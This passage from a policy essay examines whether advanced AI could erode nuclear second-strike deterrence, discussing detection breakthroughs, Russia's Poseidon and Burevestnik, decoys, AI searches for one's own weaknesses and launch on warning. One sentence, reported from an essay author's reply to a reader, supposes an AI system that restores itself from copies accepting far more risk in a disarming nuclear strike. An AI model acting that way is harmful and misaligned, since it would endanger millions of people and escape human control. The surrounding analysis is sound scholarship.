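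Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach a similar view in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, published on the legal and security website Lawfare. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Goldstein and Salib think it "far from obvious" that AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal, because nuclear weapons are old, fairly simple technology spread across land, sea and air, and because the physics of seawater limits what any acoustic sensor can detect. They complain that people often assume AI will be "arbitrarily powerful".

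Goldstein and Salib's claim that nuclear weapons "are not networked" and so cannot be hacked directly is too strong. It may be true of the warheads, but the Minuteman missiles that lost contact with their launch crews in Wyoming in 2010 depended on a shared network. They also accept that AI might attack the systems that carry launch orders.

Pimpale challenges the argument about cheap countermeasures. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage reverses. He also thinks leaders might become less reluctant to attack, because very accurate missiles could use small warheads to destroy silos with little fallout. He estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

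The point about costs is the stronger of the two, but it is hard to apply to missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. Even at a tenth of that price, it would cost $350 billion. Small warheads would also require the attacker to know more precisely where each truck or submarine was, because their explosions cover less area.

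The case for deterrence is weakest if AI improves very suddenly. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would have the least time if the advance came from better analysis of existing data, because there would be no new sensors to notice. He and Lalwani therefore urge governments to take a sudden jump seriously even if they think it unlikely.

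### Who benefits from extra time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts most of these obstacles to a disarming strike but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that varied forces and decoys would at first make an attack too uncertain to risk. The defender could use that time to build better protection, which would give it more time to improve its defenses again. But this works only if the defender has AI comparable to its rival's. Otherwise the rival would keep improving faster than the defender could respond, and varied forces would only delay the rival's ability to carry out a disarming strike.

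The essay applies this separately to different countries. The author thinks China could probably keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, so they are easier to disarm and to pressure.

For Russia, the danger the author describes is mostly economic. The United States and China would grow so much richer that Russia would have little influence beyond its nuclear weapons, and it might eventually collapse politically as the Soviet Union did. This danger differs from a disarming strike, and the evidence for it is weaker. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still cannot make it give way on matters it cares about. Moscow's nuclear weapons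 also survived the Soviet collapse.

The argument that a defender needs comparable AI is more convincing when the threat is a new kind of sensor. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that a state can hide its weapons without advanced AI, and netting and faster trucks are useful against detection methods the defender already understands. But if a rival's AI discovers a signature that nobody had noticed, a defender with much weaker AI may not learn that its weapons are exposed or know what to hide, and could spend its extra time on the wrong countermeasures.

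The essay's author adds, in reply to a reader, that some attackers would accept more damage than others. A democracy would want to be almost certain of avoiding retaliation. A dictator who could shelter from the consequences might accept more risk, and an AI system that could restore itself from copies might accept much more. Thirty surviving warheads would not deter an attacker that didn't care about what they would destroy.

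### Ways to restore the hedge

A state that fears for its existing forces has several ways to strengthen them, and they differ greatly in speed and risk:

| Measure | What it mainly protects against | How soon it could be ready | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of weapon | Methods that expose the existing legs | About ten years, perhaps less for an old design | An arms race |
| Poseidon and Burevestnik | Missile defences | More than ten years of work so far | An arms race; weapons that travel without a crew |
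| Decoys | Sensors that detect something the decoy copies | Weeks for simple ones, years for complex ones | Misplaced confidence; confusion in a crisis |
| Using AI to search one's own forces | Weaknesses nobody has noticed | The search could start at once, but some repairs take over a decade | Theft of the results |
| Launching on warning | Destruction of missiles in their silos | Already available to some states | War because of a false alarm |

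### Forces that fail for different reasons

Generous and colleagues want to add weapons that do not share the weaknesses of today's forces. They say the United States has already developed a wide range of options that it chose not to deploy, and that AI could help find more.

A small force of a new kind can greatly help a state whose other forces are exposed. If the state in the earlier example adds 20 warheads on a weapon the attacker cannot find, the number of surviving warheads rises from 30 to 50. To gain the same 20 by enlarging its existing forces, at a 3 percent survival rate, the state would have to add about 670 warheads.

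This benefit depends on the new weapon having none of the existing weapons' weaknesses. It would still need launch orders, so a flaw in command and control could disable it along with the rest of the force. Generous and colleagues do not say which undeployed weapons they mean, so it is hard to judge how different those weapons would be.

The plan might also be slow. The three note that even modest changes to an existing warhead usually take about ten years. A design that engineers had already tested could be ready sooner, but the government would still have to build it, train crews and find somewhere to base it. The three hope that "constant innovation" would keep the United States ahead, which would require a series of new weapons.

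New weapons could start an arms race because a rival cannot easily tell whether their owner wants them for retaliation or for a first strike. Slow weapons, or ones too inaccurate to destroy silos, would be less alarming in this respect.

States could also threaten retaliation that does not have to reach the enemy. Goldstein and Salib describe a weaker state hiding a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threatening to explode it there, hoping that the prospect of damage to the world's climate would deter everyone. No missile defence could stop this, but the stockpile would have to stay hidden, so a detection breakthrough could expose it too. An accident could also be catastrophic for every country.

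### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia has developed two unusual weapons that might diversify a nuclear force. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a potentially unlimited range.

Russia built Poseidon and Burevestnik mainly to get past American missile defences. Poseidon travels under water and Burevestnik flies through the atmosphere on an unpredictable route, so neither would face interceptors designed to hit warheads in space. Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, traces the decision to build them to 2001, when the United States announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Russian leaders came to fear that the United States could strike first with accurate conventional weapons and then shoot down the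 missiles that survived. Many experts in both countries thought American defences could never do this well enough to matter.

Poseidon torpedoes are less useful as a hedge against detection, because submarines carry them. Once released, a Poseidon is hard to intercept. It can reportedly travel 10,000 kilometres and dive to 1,000 metres, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). But the first submarine built to carry it, the Khabarovsk, reportedly holds six, and Russia plans three submarines of this class. A rival that learned to find submarines could sink them with the torpedoes still inside, unless Russia released the torpedoes first.

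Burevestnik's launchers would also have to survive the first attack. In its October 2025 test, the missile reportedly flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, averaging roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*, adds that it is believed to leave a radioactive trail, which would be a signature that ordinary cruise missiles do not have.

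Both weapons were slow to develop. Workers began building the Khabarovsk in July 2014, and the navy expected to have it by 2020, but it reportedly first went to sea in August 2026. That month, aircraft and ships gathered in the Arctic, apparently for more Burevestnik tests. Putin announced six weapons in 2018, including these two, and *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) mentions reports of technical problems and delays in some of the six. A state that waited for a detection breakthrough before starting such a project would probably finish too late.

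The tests have also added to pressure for an arms race. Starchak reports that American conservatives want to resume nuclear testing and enlarge the arsenal, and that people are discussing an American version of Poseidon. Russian officials say they don't have to announce Poseidon tests in advance, which Starchak thinks could keep the United States on constant alert. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes Russia as the only state so far willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear-armed system. If a crisis ended while a torpedo was deep under water, the government that launched it might be unable to recall it.

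### Decoys and deception

Decoys are usually the quickest way to make an attack harder. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used large numbers of decoys that copy the look, heat and radar reflection of real weapons, and both have wasted ammunition on them. AI could make decoys more convincing. The Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could adjust the traces they give off to imitate a missile submarine. If ten submarines went to sea with 40 such drones and a rival could not tell them apart, it would have to track and attack 50 targets.

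AI might also let a defender insert false pictures into a rival's satellite data, or feed misleading information to the systems that analyse it. This could work even against an excellent sensor, because it would corrupt the data after the sensor collected it. But the defender would need access to the rival's systems, and the rival would look for signs of tampering.

Simple decoys might be ready within weeks, but a fleet of submarine-like drones would take years. A defender that trusted its decoys might also neglect its other forces, then learn too late that a new sensor could tell real weapons from decoys. The MX shelters carried the same risk.

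Widespread deception could make a crisis calmer or more dangerous. An attacker that is unsure what it sees has less reason to strike first. But governments that cannot tell how strong their rivals are may build more weapons and take greater risks to gather intelligence. False data could also cause an accident if it made a state believe its rival was preparing an attack.

### Searching one's own forces with AI

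A state with advanced AI can use it to look for weaknesses before a rival does. Generous and colleagues want American nuclear laboratories to do this on a very large scale. They guess that rivals are using AI agents, or soon will, to generate and test tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs every week. Lalwani also recommends rigorous reviews of nuclear systems, especially for flaws that hackers could exploit.

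Publicly known progress has been modest. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

This is the only one of the five measures that could reveal an unknown weakness, and a government could begin it immediately. But if fixing the weakness requires a new class of submarine, the government might need decoys or another kind of weapon in the meantime.

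The search would also produce a detailed list of the state's own weaknesses. A spy who stole the list could give a rival the results of the whole programme, as John Walker gave Moscow secrets about American submarine operations. A state without advanced AI would have to rely on an ally or a foreign company to run the search, and trust them with information about its nuclear forces.

### Launching before the attack lands

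Launching on warning is the most immediate fallback for a state with missiles in silos. If crews in the earlier example launched half of the 400 land-based missiles before the attack arrived, and the attacker destroyed 99 percent of the rest and did as well as before against the other two legs, the state would have 228 warheads for retaliation instead of 30. Launching on warning is very tempting because no other measure could do as much as quickly.

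Launching on warning cannot protect submarines that an enemy sinks without warning, and a capable attacker would try to prevent the launch. Pimpale expects submarines to be able to fire missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If a government needs eight minutes to detect an attack, check the evidence and send an order, a 30-minute warning would leave the leader 22 minutes to decide, but a ten-minute warning would leave two. An attacker might also use AI to find flaws in the warning system that make it possible to delay the alarm or make officials doubt it.

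The main danger of launching on warning is that a leader might launch because of a false alarm. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of this each year would add up to about 3 percent over 30 years. To be worthwhile, the policy would have to prevent a greater danger than that. Nobody can measure either risk, so a government would be accepting a known way to start a nuclear war by accident in order to prevent an attack that might never come. Pimpale warns that states may come to rely more on launching on warning well before anyone can carry out a disarming strike, simply because they believe AI will make one possible.

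Governments could reduce the time pressure by letting officers launch without the president, or by building systems that retaliate automatically. Goldstein and Salib mention a version that would fire unless someone regularly sent it a coded message not to. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, it would let a leader wait for proof of an attack, but it could start a war if a communications failure blocked the message. North Korea has already said that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.
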